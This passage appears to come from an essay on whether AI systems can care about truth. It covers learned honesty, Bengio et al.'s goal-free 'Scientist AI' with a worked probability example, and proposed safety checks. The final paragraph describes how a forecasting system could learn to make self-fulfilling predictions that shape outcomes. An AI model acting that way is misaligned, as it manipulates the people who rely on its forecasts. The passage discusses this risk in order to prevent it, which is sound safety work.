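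A concern learned through approval can still become genuine. Parents praise children for owning up long before the children understand why honesty matters, and some of those children become adults who tell the truth even when nobody would find out. Williams's account depends on this kind of upbringing. A useful test for a model would be whether it keeps checking a convenient answer when nothing suggests it will be rewarded for finding a mistake. Passing would be evidence of a stable disposition, but it wouldn't prove that the model cares about truth.

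*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes separating accuracy from concern altogether. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it or please anyone. One part would produce theories that might account for the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

Suppose a comet is late, and the evidence gives a probability of 0.7 that jets of gas slowed it and 0.3 that a planet pulled it off course. If the probability that it appears this month is 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, the system should put the overall probability at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. It could work this out without repeating what most people say about comets. It could also treat people's statements as observations to explain, and conclude, for example, that those who write that Sydney is Australia's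 capital are mistaken.

If Scientist AI worked, it would be much more accurate than a thermometer but would care about truth no more than a thermometer does. It is designed to have no goals because Bengio and colleagues fear that a powerful system with goals would pursue them even if doing so harmed people. They suggest using it to check whether other systems' actions are safe, though someone else would have to decide which questions were worth asking.

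It may be hard to train a system to make forecasts without also giving it goals. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. If training rewarded a system for forecasts that came true after people had read them, the system could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. As a precaution, Butlin's account suggests scoring the system only on outcomes that its answers could not have affected. It would then have no opportunity during training to learn to give answers for their effects.
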